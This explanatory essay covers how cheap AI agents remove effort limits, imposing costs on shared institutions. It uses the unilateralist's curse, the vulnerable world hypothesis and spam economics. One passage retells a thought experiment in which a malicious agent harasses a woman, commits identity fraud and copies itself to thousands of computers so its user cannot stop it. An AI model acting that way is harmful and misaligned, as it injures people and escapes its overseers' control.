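# Cheap AI agents and the costs that individual action imposes on others

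## What changes when acting on a preference costs almost nothing

An AI agent is a system that can use tools and act for someone with some autonomy. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Suppose a traveller whose flight landed four hours late wants compensation. The traveller only has to type one sentence, and an agent can look up the rules, find the airline's claim form, fill it in, and write again a fortnight later if nobody has replied. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a study of the economics of such agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish them from older software by their ability to work towards a goal without a person overseeing each step.

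The traveller gains, but someone at the airline has to read the claim. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. For example, someone who practises the drums at night disturbs the neighbours, and someone who plants a cherry tree benefits them.

Many of the externalities of cheap action arise through shared resources, which many people can draw on and which each person's use depletes for others. Economists call these common-pool resources. Examples include the appointments at a doctor's surgery and a claims clerk's working hours.

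AI removes much of the friction in acting on a preference, meaning the effort, money, skill or time that the action requires. Friction limits how many people act. If a shop requires the original receipt and a trip to the post office for a £10 refund, few of the customers who are owed the money will claim it. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Narayanan cites a Californian cybersecurity firm that cut the time it took to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. Software is getting cheaper too, and a person who wants a program that checks a booking site every ten seconds no longer needs to know how to write one. In a passage on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), the programmer Geoffrey Litt asked what happens if code becomes a hundred times cheaper, and expected people to own tools made for themselves instead of renting copies of somebody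 else's.

Some of what agents do is existing work done faster. Shahidi and colleagues think the larger effect may come from tasks nobody would have attempted before, because agents lower the threshold of what is "worth doing".

### Effort as an unwritten limit

Many institutions never had to decide how much use they could handle, because the effort of using them kept the numbers down. arXiv, the website where scientists post papers before journal review, is a well-documented example. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a "practical limit" to how fast anyone could produce papers, so the site's volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions then doubled in two years, and in October 2026 arXiv set a limit for everyone.

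Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, on Schneier on Security, that older systems relied on the difficulty of writing and thinking to limit how much they received. Their first example is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking stories in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many senders had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the output. The magazine later reopened submissions.

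Narayanan's list shows how many institutions had relied on effort in this way. It covers 50 kinds of interaction, including obvious ones (cold emails, cover letters, product reviews) and less obvious ones such as patent applications, insurance claims, comments at planning meetings, literary competitions, dating messages, recommendation letters and reports to whistleblower tip lines. Narayanan grades the evidence for each kind, which varies a good deal in quality, and flags claims that are unverified or come from interested parties. Because he set out to collect cases where cheap AI threatens to overwhelm a recipient, the list is good evidence of breadth but little evidence of how often the extra traffic does more good than harm.

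Effort limited who could act on a preference, but neither fairly nor accurately. Schneier and Sanders note that the rich have always been able to hire people to write for them, and they welcome the spread of that help to job seekers, citizens writing to their representatives and scientists whose first language is not English. An essayist for the technical publisher O'Reilly describes the same trade-off in the history of books. Before the printing press, a scribe needed a year to make one copy. That scarcity roughly filtered out books that didn't deserve a reader's time, but it also shut out anyone without Latin or a patron. Print removed both the filter and the barrier. By 1545 the scholar Conrad Gessner was complaining of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books", but the first learned journals, whose editors chose what was worth reading, did not appear until 1665.

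A replacement limit needs some basis, and people can dispute that basis, which they couldn't do with the old limit. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap fits the flow of papers to the hours its volunteers have, when the flow ought to depend on how much science people are doing. That describes the cap fairly, but the old limit didn't depend on the amount of science either, since it came from the time papers took to write.

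### A model with numbers

A simple model shows when removing effort helps on balance. Suppose 100 people can each take one action, such as filing a claim. The benefit of acting is spread evenly across them, from 0 for the least interested person to 10 for the most interested. Each person acts if their own benefit exceeds the effort. Each act also harms other people by an amount *h*, which the person acting ignores.

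The cost *h* is mostly somebody's time. The O'Reilly essayist had an AI agent produce a complete research paper, with experiments, equations and a bibliography, at almost no cost. He estimated that an expert would need two or three minutes to see that it was worthless, and much longer to explain why.

Start with an effort of 5. The 50 people whose benefit is above 5 act. Their benefits average 7.5, so together they gain 375, and they spend 250 on effort, which leaves 125. Other people lose 50*h*. Now let effort fall to 0. All 100 people act, they gain 500, they spend nothing, and other people lose 100*h*. The change in total welfare is

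(500 − 100*h*) − (125 − 50*h*) = 375 − 50*h*.

| Harm per act (*h*) | Welfare at effort 5 | Welfare at effort 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 500 | +375 |
| 2 | 25 | 300 | +275 |
| 5 | −125 | 0 | +125 |
| 7.5 | −250 | −250 | 0 |
| 10 | −375 | −500 | −125 |

The break-even point of 7.5 looks high, since even the average person who acts under the old regime gains no more than that. It is that high because 250 of the 375 is effort that the original 50 people no longer spend. The 50 newcomers contribute only 125, an average of 2.5 each, so once *h* passes 2.5 their acts do more harm than good. When *h* is between 2.5 and 7.5, a clerk can correctly say that the new claims are not worth handling, even though the tool has made people better off overall, as a user might say.

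If *h* is negative, the act helps others, as a good report of a software bug does. Any reduction in the effort it takes is then a gain, and it is good that more people act as a result.

Effort is also a wasteful way to keep people out. If a fee of 5 replaces an effort of 5, the same 50 people act, but the 250 they pay in total goes to somebody instead of being lost. At *h* = 5, this makes welfare 125 instead of −125. Economists call a charge that matches the harm to others Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou. Shahidi and colleagues see that logic in "pay-per-crawl", a feature from the network company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge automated visitors. A fee is unfair in its own way, because £5 is a larger obstacle to some people than to others.

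The model also assumes that acting takes the same effort for everyone, so the people who stay out are exactly those with the least to gain. The point about hired writers casts doubt on this assumption. Suppose instead that the 50 people who stay out are those who cannot afford help, regardless of how much they would gain. Their average benefit is then 5, so their acts are worth having until *h* reaches 5, twice the earlier figure.

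Other changes push the opposite way. The figure of 7.5 depends on each person acting once, and an agent has no reason to stop at one. Let a single person among the hundred act a thousand times while the other 99 act once. There are now 1,099 acts where there were 50, so the added harm is 1,049*h*. If the repeats bring the sender nothing more, the private gain is still 375 and the break-even point falls to about 0.36. Allow the sender a benefit of 0.1 from every repeat and it rises only to about 0.45. (It would climb above 7.5 if the keenest sender gained as much from every repeat as from the first. But someone who pays nothing per act has reason to carry on until the next one is worth almost nothing.)

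NIH (2025), the American agency that funds medical research, found that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct grant applications in a single round. It now accepts at most six a year from each lead researcher, and expects the limit to affect relatively few people.

The other assumption is that *h* stays the same however many people act. A claims office with spare hours can absorb a few more letters, but once it is full, each new letter delays all the others. If each act does *h* of harm to others when 50 people act and 2*h* when 100 do, total harm rises from 50*h* to 200*h*. The change in welfare is then 375 − 150*h*, and the break-even value of *h* drops to 2.5.

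Imas and Krishnan observed an extreme version in a simulated market, according to the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem. When every participant used an AI agent, congestion cut welfare by 88%, and most of the gains returned once the experimenters introduced prices. The 88% figure is specific to that simulation and would not carry over to a real claims office. The model predicts the recovery under prices, since a price makes each participant take account of the crowding.

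### Overuse, one-is-enough and loss of signal

The model describes overuse, in which many acts that are each close to harmless add up to more than a shared resource can bear. No single claimant is to blame, and any one of them could stay at home without making a noticeable difference. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave this pattern its usual name, the tragedy of the commons.

*Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023), an essay by the economist Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, was an early application of the idea to AI agents. Hammond imagines a jilted man who gives a malicious agent his former girlfriend's photographs, location and food allergies, and tells it to terrorise her. The agent threatens her by phone in synthetic voices, keeps sending her food she is allergic to, and applies for credit cards in her name. The man later regrets this but cannot stop the agent,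 which has copied itself to thousands of computers. In the end she downloads an agent of her own. Hammond concludes that "a small minority of people" acting this way would be enough to produce an "agentic tragedy of the commons".

Two parts of his thought experiment apply to ordinary use, even though his villain means harm and most people who send a claim or a job application do not. First, only a few people are needed when each can act without limit, as in the model with one prolific sender. Second, the victim responds by taking up the same tool, which adds to the load. Hammond has since extended the argument to public institutions. In an interview with the research group Forethought, he discussed "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators, borrowing the term for an attack in which many machines send a website so many requests that it can no longer serve anyone.

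Some harms take only one person to cause, a pattern called the one-is-enough failure. If 99 guests keep quiet about a surprise party and one mentions it, the surprise is over. In the model, all 100 people stay at home when acting takes an effort of 10, but one person acts when it takes 9.9. If that one act does all the damage, the restraint of the other 99 prevents none of it. This can happen without malice, because in a large enough group of well-meaning people, someone is likely to misjudge the case. Philosophers call this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

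A quota of one act per person greatly reduces overuse but does nothing here. Cheap software also removes a check on projects. A project that once needed a team also needed the team's agreement, so a doubtful colleague or funder could stop it. Someone who can build the same thing alone with an agent never has to hear their objections.

Loss of signal makes an act less meaningful, and this can happen even when the recipient has time to spare. A signal is an observable act from which others can learn something because not everyone would spend the money or effort to do it. In *Plausible Sentence Generators*, Doctorow (2023) describes a lawyer's threatening letter that read as though an expensive firm had drafted it. The prose was bloated and pompous, but the recipient could still infer that the sender was angry enough to spend $600 on a threat. Once anyone can get the same letter for free, the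 recipient can no longer use it to tell whether the sender is ready to sue or only mildly annoyed.

In the model, when writing a claim takes an effort of 5, a clerk who receives one knows that it matters to the claimant by at least 5, and by 7.5 on average. When it takes no effort, everybody writes and the average is 5, which the clerk would have guessed without reading any claims. The 25 people who care most send half of the claims in the first case but only a quarter in the second, so the clerk has a harder time finding them. Those 25 people lose too, because they no longer have an easy way to show that they are in earnest.

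The same act can cause both overuse and loss of signal. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of customised cover letters. When AI makes these easy to write, employers spend more time screening them and find it harder to pick the right candidate. They expect platforms to respond by making some acts harder again, for instance by charging people for each post.

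## When one person is enough: the unilateralist's curse

On Christmas Day 1859, a ship from England reached Melbourne with 24 rabbits for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted to shoot them for sport on his estate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) quotes him as saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Within six years, Austin had killed 20,000 rabbits on his own land. The animals spread at about 100 km a year and now cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million annually, according to *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022).

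Austin had some reason for optimism. Colonists had been bringing rabbits, mostly tame ones, to Australia since 1788, and in 70 years hardly any had spread far from where people released them. His shipment included wild rabbits, which Alves and colleagues think were better suited to life outdoors. They compared the DNA of 62 rabbits from across the mainland and traced 57 of them, all closely related, to that shipment. Alves called the finding a reminder that one person's actions can devastate an environment (*DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, University of Cambridge press release, 2022). Many other people could have imported wild rabbits and didn't, but their restraint didn't protect the country.

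Austin acted partly for sport, but people who care only about the public good can produce the same result. In the late 1970s perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. They accepted that the article might help other countries build the bomb, but thought the benefits outweighed that risk. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether they were wrong, but either way the magazine made the decision for everyone who had judged differently.

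The unilateralist's curse, in which one well-meaning person's misjudgement is enough, grows stronger as more people become able to act.

### The model

Suppose that *N* people could each start the same project on their own. Its true value to everyone is *V*\*, which is positive if the project would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows *V*\*, but each person has an estimate equal to *V*\* plus an independent random error. Each person starts the project if their estimate is above zero.

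Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. If the project is harmful, a person correctly leaves it alone when their error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which happens with probability *F*(−*V*\*). All *N* people leave it alone with probability *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*. So the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a project with *V*\* = −1 does harm about equal to the size of a typical error. One person alone would start it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person starts it is 49.9% with four people, 57.8% with five, and 97% with twenty, even though each person judges correctly 84% of the time. The table extends the calculation to worse projects and larger groups.

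| True value *V*\* | 1 person | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% | 74% | almost 100% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3% | almost 100% |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 25% |

A small group is unlikely to act on an obviously terrible idea, because hardly anyone makes so large a mistake. As the group grows, it becomes more likely that someone will. The chance that someone acts reaches one half at about 4 people when *V*\* is −1, about 500 when it is −3, and about 22,000 when it is −4.

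The 25% in the bottom corner is probably too low for real crowds, because it is based on the assumption that everyone's judgement is about equally good. Suppose that one person in a thousand makes errors three times as large as the rest. A million people would then include a thousand of these poor judges, and about 48 of them would think the −5 project worth doing, so it would almost certainly happen.

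The problem arises even if people aren't optimists. In the model, each person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the average estimate in a large group is very accurate. But the project goes ahead if the person with the highest estimate favors it, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Bostrom and colleagues took the idea from auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. If bidders are all guessing what an oil field is worth, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most.

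Errors in the other direction rarely stop a good project. If *V*\* is +1 and five people could act, the chance that all five will be too cautious is only about 1 in 10,000. The opposite is true when any one person can block a project. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so a single pessimist among them can stop a good one.

The harm is greatest when nobody can undo the project. Even when people can reverse it, they waste effort doing so. Bostrom and colleagues mention a possible "tug-o-war" in which one side keeps starting the project and the other keeps stopping it.

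### More people able to act, and one adviser for all of them

*N* in the formula is the number of people who could carry out the project alone. AI agents increase *N*, most directly by letting one person do work that used to take a team.

If a project needs five specialists, any one of them can stop it by refusing to take part. When *V*\* is −1 and they judge independently, the project goes ahead only if all five misjudge it, which has about a one in 10,000 chance of happening. If each specialist has an agent that can do the other four's work, any of them can go ahead alone, and the chance rises to 57.8%. But needing all five to agree also blocks good projects. One with *V*\* = +1 would go ahead only 42% of the time without agents, and almost certainly with them.

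Agents also make it possible for people to act who would never have been on the team. These people may know less about the subject than the specialists, in which case their errors are larger as well as more numerous.

A second effect reduces this risk. If many people ask the same AI model whether their plan is wise, their errors are no longer independent. If all twenty people adopt the model's estimate, they act as one person would, and the chance that a −1 project goes ahead falls from 97% to 16%. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from the model and half from their own judgment, the chance is about 65%.

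The drawback is that they all make the same mistakes. With independent errors, the chance that most of the twenty will favour the −1 project is only about 1 in 15,000. If they all adopt the model's estimate, there is a 16% chance that all twenty will favour it. That is worse if the damage grows with the number of people who act, and it makes a second opinion much less useful.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* described this problem using a guru instead of a model. If 90% of a population take their opinion from one guru, an action the guru favours appears to have overwhelming support, even though the 90% contribute only one independent judgement. The views of the other 10%, who reached them in many different ways, may be better evidence.

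### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. Someone who is acting for the common good, and who knows that others could do the same thing alone, should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to keep the group from starting too many projects. If each person can block a project, each should become less willing to block it. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle.

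People can deliberate together, sharing evidence and reasoning until, ideally, they agree. This works well when it is possible, but the people concerned may not know who the others are, and the discussion itself can cause the harm. Scientists who have found a way to make a virus more dangerous cannot ask every virologist whether to reveal it, because asking would reveal it.

People can instead discount their own estimates. A bidder who understands the winner's curse asks what the oil field is likely to be worth if everyone else thinks it is worth less, and bids accordingly. Similarly, a person about to act can ask what the project is likely to be worth if nobody else has thought it worth starting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people when the values of possible projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A person working alone should act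 on any estimate above 0. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on one above about 1.

The higher bar prevents many harmful projects but also some good ones. At *V*\* = −1, four people who use a bar of 1 start the project 9% of the time instead of 49.9%. At *V*\* = +1, they start it 94% of the time instead of nearly always.

The third way is to keep one's own opinion but defer when deciding whether to act. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of letting only the tallest person decide. This works surprisingly well, because one person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, whereas the highest of five estimates is usually too high. More sensible versions are to obey existing laws and customs, or to hold a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material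 from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the next year.

The table compares these methods for a group of five, using the same bell-curve errors.

| How the five decide | A harmful project (−1) goes ahead | A good project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
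| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Averaging and voting do best, but both work only if the five can find one another. A person at home with an AI agent usually has no idea who else is considering the same project. In such cases, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining a vote, and acting only if you think most of the people who could do the project would be in favour. This corrects only part of the problem, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still helps if the most enthusiastic people realise they are unusual.

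It is also hard to say who should have a vote, even an imaginary one. Suppose two of the three people who could start a project are in favour, while almost all of the millions it would affect are against it. Counting only the three seems wrong. It may also bias the result, since some people never learned how to start the project because they thought it was a bad idea.

### Would sensible people fall for it?

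The people in the basic model naively act on their estimates as if nobody else had an opinion, even though they know the estimates are unreliable. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), sketches what more thoughtful people would do. In its example, each person sees a green light if the project seems good and a red one if it seems bad, and a green light is right 75% of the time. The group does better if its members sometimes ignore a green light than if they always act on it.

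Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and 15 people each see such a light, which is wrong a quarter of the time in either case. If anyone who sees green goes ahead, a bad project will happen 99% of the time.

Suppose one person, Ana, sees green. Her decision matters only if the other 14 hold back, because otherwise the project happens anyway. If they do hold back, and each is following their light, then all 14 saw red. With 14 red lights and her one green, the odds that the project is bad are about 1.6 million to one, so she should hold back too.

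However, the other 14 can reason in the same way. If everyone holds back regardless of what they see, the others' inaction is not evidence that they saw red, and Ana should trust her green light. The solution is for each person who sees green to act only some of the time. In this example the stable rate is about 15%, at which nobody can improve the result by changing only their own behaviour.

A bad project now goes ahead 43% of the time instead of 99%, and even in an enormous group the figure stays at about 42%. The claim that disaster becomes certain as *N* grows therefore depends on people being naive.

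But this caution only partly solves the problem. The careful group also misses 18% of good projects, while a simple majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational people could manage the curse without speaking to each other, but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculation. People would also need a reasonable idea of *N*, which is harder to estimate when anyone with an AI agent might be included.

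### The case for acting alone

Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues admit that, judging by history, it is not clear that universal obedience to the principle of conformity would have made the world better. They were blunter in the 2013 version, where they called it "embarrassing" that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have listened to the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

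The example that remains in the published paper is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among those colleagues and followed the result, he would have stayed silent.

The two versions of the paper offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who were wrong. Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the American public, which might have gone the other way. Humanity may also have been lucky. Bostrom and colleagues concede that luck seems a poor explanation for centuries of good results, but they answer that the results may not have been independent. If they all depended on whether science was beneficial, a single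 piece of luck could explain them.

Bostrom and colleagues' most persuasive reply is that other pressures already held people back. If scholars were far too deferential to authority, the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, and removing the curse alone would have made things worse. They suspect that scientists have since become much less deferential, because they win prizes for being original and first.

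*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this last step. It lists pressures that are as strong as ever, including loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters, and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. Its heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to the specific harm it would do instead of appealing to a general rule of caution. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), adds that people's instinct to conform may already provide about as much caution as the curse requires.

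These examples are weaker evidence against the model than they appear. The model assumes that everyone who holds back has made an independent and unselfish estimate of the common good, and the slaveholders who opposed Tubman had not. Commenters on the LessWrong post made the same point about Galileo's opponents and Ellsberg's colleagues. Semmelweis could try handwashing on one ward and stop if it failed, so a mistake would have done little harm. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, is on the list for *not* setting something in motion.

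AI agents weaken only some of the existing pressures against acting alone. They make an idea easier to carry out but do much less to reduce the fear of losing a job or a friend. The case for extra caution is therefore probably strongest where difficulty was the main restraint, as with writing and releasing software, and weakest where the main restraint was fear of the consequences, as with whistleblowing.

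In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Armstrong raises a different doubt, about how often the curse matters in practice. He accepts the theory but argues that institutions already deal with most cases. For example, a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria, but might also have side effects, should pass it on, because years of later tests exist to catch the dangerous ones. Similarly, a market needs entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless. The curse is a useful warning to the entrepreneur, who will probably fail, but society would not necessarily be better off if nobody tried.

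Armstrong would reserve the extra caution for small chances of enormous harm, weakly regulated activities, and new technologies. He thinks a large technology company should take more care than a small one, since regulators can more easily withdraw a small company's product. This distinction becomes less reliable when one person can release a program that copies itself or publish a file that thousands download within an hour. The need for caution depends on whether anyone can catch the mistake after the person has acted, and a single person's project may face no further test.

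### When people act for themselves

Most people who use an AI agent want a refund, a job or a booking, and aren't trying to estimate the common good. The formula still applies in a sense, because with more people it is more likely that at least one wants to do any given thing. But here people differ in what they want, and none of them need be mistaken.

If 20 neighbours share a quiet courtyard and any of them could start practising the trumpet there, the one who starts is probably the one who likes the trumpet most. That person has correctly judged their own enjoyment, so learning that the other 19 don't want to play gives them no reason to reconsider.

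This undermines two of the three ways of following the principle of conformity. Sharing evidence may reveal how much the noise bothers people, but it won't make their interests the same. Discounting one's own estimate is pointless when the estimate is right. That leaves deference, and a self-interested person needs a reason to defer, such as a rule, a charge or the neighbours' disapproval.

The outcome also isn't necessarily bad. If the trumpeter gains more than the others lose, the playing is worth having, although the others might fairly ask for compensation. Self-interest can also lead to too little action. An employee who reports a dangerous fault may lose their job while strangers benefit, so the fault may go unreported however many employees know about it.

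Many real decisions mix the two, because people who stand to gain from a project tend to believe that it would be good for everyone. If having a stake in a project raises a person's estimate of its value by 1, the chance that this person would start a project worth −3 rises from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 44. Austin's rabbits may be an example, because someone who wants to hunt, as he did, will readily believe that a few rabbits are harmless.

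### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In all of these cases, the damage one person can do is assumed to be limited. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen without that limit. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black (a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it).

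Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists did not choose this, and could not have known it before studying the question. In the imaginary world, a government could try to keep the method secret by closing physics departments. But students would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Someone opposed to the secrecy might then publish the method on principle, as *The Progressive* did, and Bostrom cites the unilateralist's curse at this point.

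The curse explains how the secret gets out, but Bostrom attributes the explosions to the range of human motives, not to people misjudging the common good. He argues that motives vary so widely that, for almost any terrible act, some small fraction of people would commit it, whether from hatred, delusion, curiosity or a plan for extortion. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000 people. At that rate, even if only a million people had the means to destroy civilisation, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would be willing to do it.

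A technology's danger depends on how easy it is to use and how much each use destroys. If a nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at controlling what individuals and states do. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

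He considers four remedies. Stopping technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be catastrophic, though delaying particularly dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones makes sense. Changing people's motives would help little. Halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of willing people it would take to cause a catastrophe is uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, and a factor of two is small by comparison.

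That leaves very effective policing and stronger global governance. To illustrate such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings as they arrive and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. Global governance would be needed because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else. He also argues that it may be too late to start building a surveillance system once a threat is clear, since the system would take years to build and a dangerous method could spread within days.

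The main criticism is that such a system could itself be catastrophic. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect a dictatorship from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. He says he is not judging whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The economist Robin Hanson objects to that omission in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, arguing that if it is worth looking for new reasons to want more government, it is equally worth looking for new dangers in it. Cremer and Kemp (2021) similarly argue in *Democratising Risk* that researchers who study human extinction must account for the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent it.

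The unilateralist's curse strengthens this criticism. A surveillance system reduces the number of people who can build a bomb, but it gives its controllers the power to do something else that nobody could reverse. Even if they meant well, they might misjudge whether to do it. If several governments each ran such a system, any one of them could make that mistake.

Hanson also doubts the factual premise that individuals are becoming able to do more damage over time. Writing in 2018, he said he had seen no data showing this. He quoted Anders Sandberg, one of the three philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, who had looked for such a trend among small groups and found no strong one. Past records are limited evidence about the hypothesis, which concerns a technology that nobody has yet invented, but they do count against the view that the danger has been growing steadily.

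Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes the opposite possibility, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technologies that make such destruction nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even without new powers of control. He takes both possibilities seriously and wants a response that keeps most of the benefits of an open society. One option is to put more effort into protective technology. Markets supply too little of it because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. He suggests taxing technologies that impose costs on others.

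Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Fewer people could then take the dangerous step, and there would be no need to watch everyone else. This works only if the danger depends on something scarce enough to control, so it would fail in his thought experiment where a nuclear bomb can be made from glass, metal and batteries.

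## Email spam and ticket bots

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the Digital Equipment Corporation, sent an advertisement for computers to about 400 people on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. By 2012 spammers were sending about 100 billion emails a day, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Sending spam costs almost nothing but burdens other people, and because it has gone on for decades, there is a long record of attempts to stop it.

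### What a message earns and what it costs

For years, nobody outside the business knew how often spam led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) found out in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge). They changed some of the instructions passing through the network so that links in part of its spam led to a copy of the spammers' online pharmacy that the researchers ran themselves. The copy recorded what visitors tried to buy and showed an error message at the checkout, so nobody paid.

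Storm sent 347.6 million of these pharmacy messages, and the receiving mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempts to buy something, or one attempt for every 12.4 million messages sent. The rate is uncertain because, with so few attempts, chance alone could have made the count 19 or 40.

The 28 orders came to about $2,730, or $7.86 per million messages. The researchers had altered only about 1.5% of Storm's output, and they estimated that the whole network could bring in $3.5 million a year.

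At the time, hiring somebody else's botnet cost about $80 per million messages, ten times what Storm's messages earned. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending the spam on their own behalf. Sending another million messages cost them almost nothing, because other people owned the computers and paid for the electricity.

Spammers can send a large volume of email despite a very low response rate because each extra message costs them almost nothing. A shop that pays 5p for each leaflet and makes £20 on each sale has to stop when fewer than one leaflet in 400 brings in a customer. A botnet's operator doesn't face that limit. A falling response rate can even lead a spammer to send more. If a filter blocks half of the messages, the spammer can make up for it by sending twice as many.

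Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. That is a loss of about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The costs include time spent deleting junk, important messages that end up in the wrong folder, and filtering services. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, points out that they also include mail servers with more than five times the capacity that email would otherwise need. In a working-paper version of their study, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that spam's ratio of harm to gain was three times that of car theft.

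The ratio is rough and probably too low, because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue and because revenue is larger than profit. However, Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) puts the spammers' benefit at about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to 67.

Each spam message does very little harm. If spammers send 100 billion messages a day, $20 billion a year in harm is about a twentieth of a cent per message, so no recipient has a reason to pursue the sender. In the effort-threshold model, sending a message is an act that does little harm, though about a hundred times more harm than good, and one person can repeat it hundreds of millions of times.

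### Charging for each message

Each spam message earns so little that a very small charge should be enough to stop spam. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have cost the pharmacy campaign $10 per million messages and made it lose money. Someone who sends 40 emails a day would pay about 15 cents a year.

Collecting such small sums would cost more than they are worth. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computation from senders instead. Before sending an email, a computer would have to spend a few seconds solving a puzzle whose answer takes almost no time to check. Most people would not notice the delay, but it would slow down anyone sending millions of messages.

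The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. The sender has to find a number that, when combined with the recipient's address and the date, produces a hash starting with 20 binary zeros. The only way to find one is by trial and error, which takes about a million attempts on average. The recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. Because the puzzle includes the address, a spammer cannot reuse one answer for other recipients.

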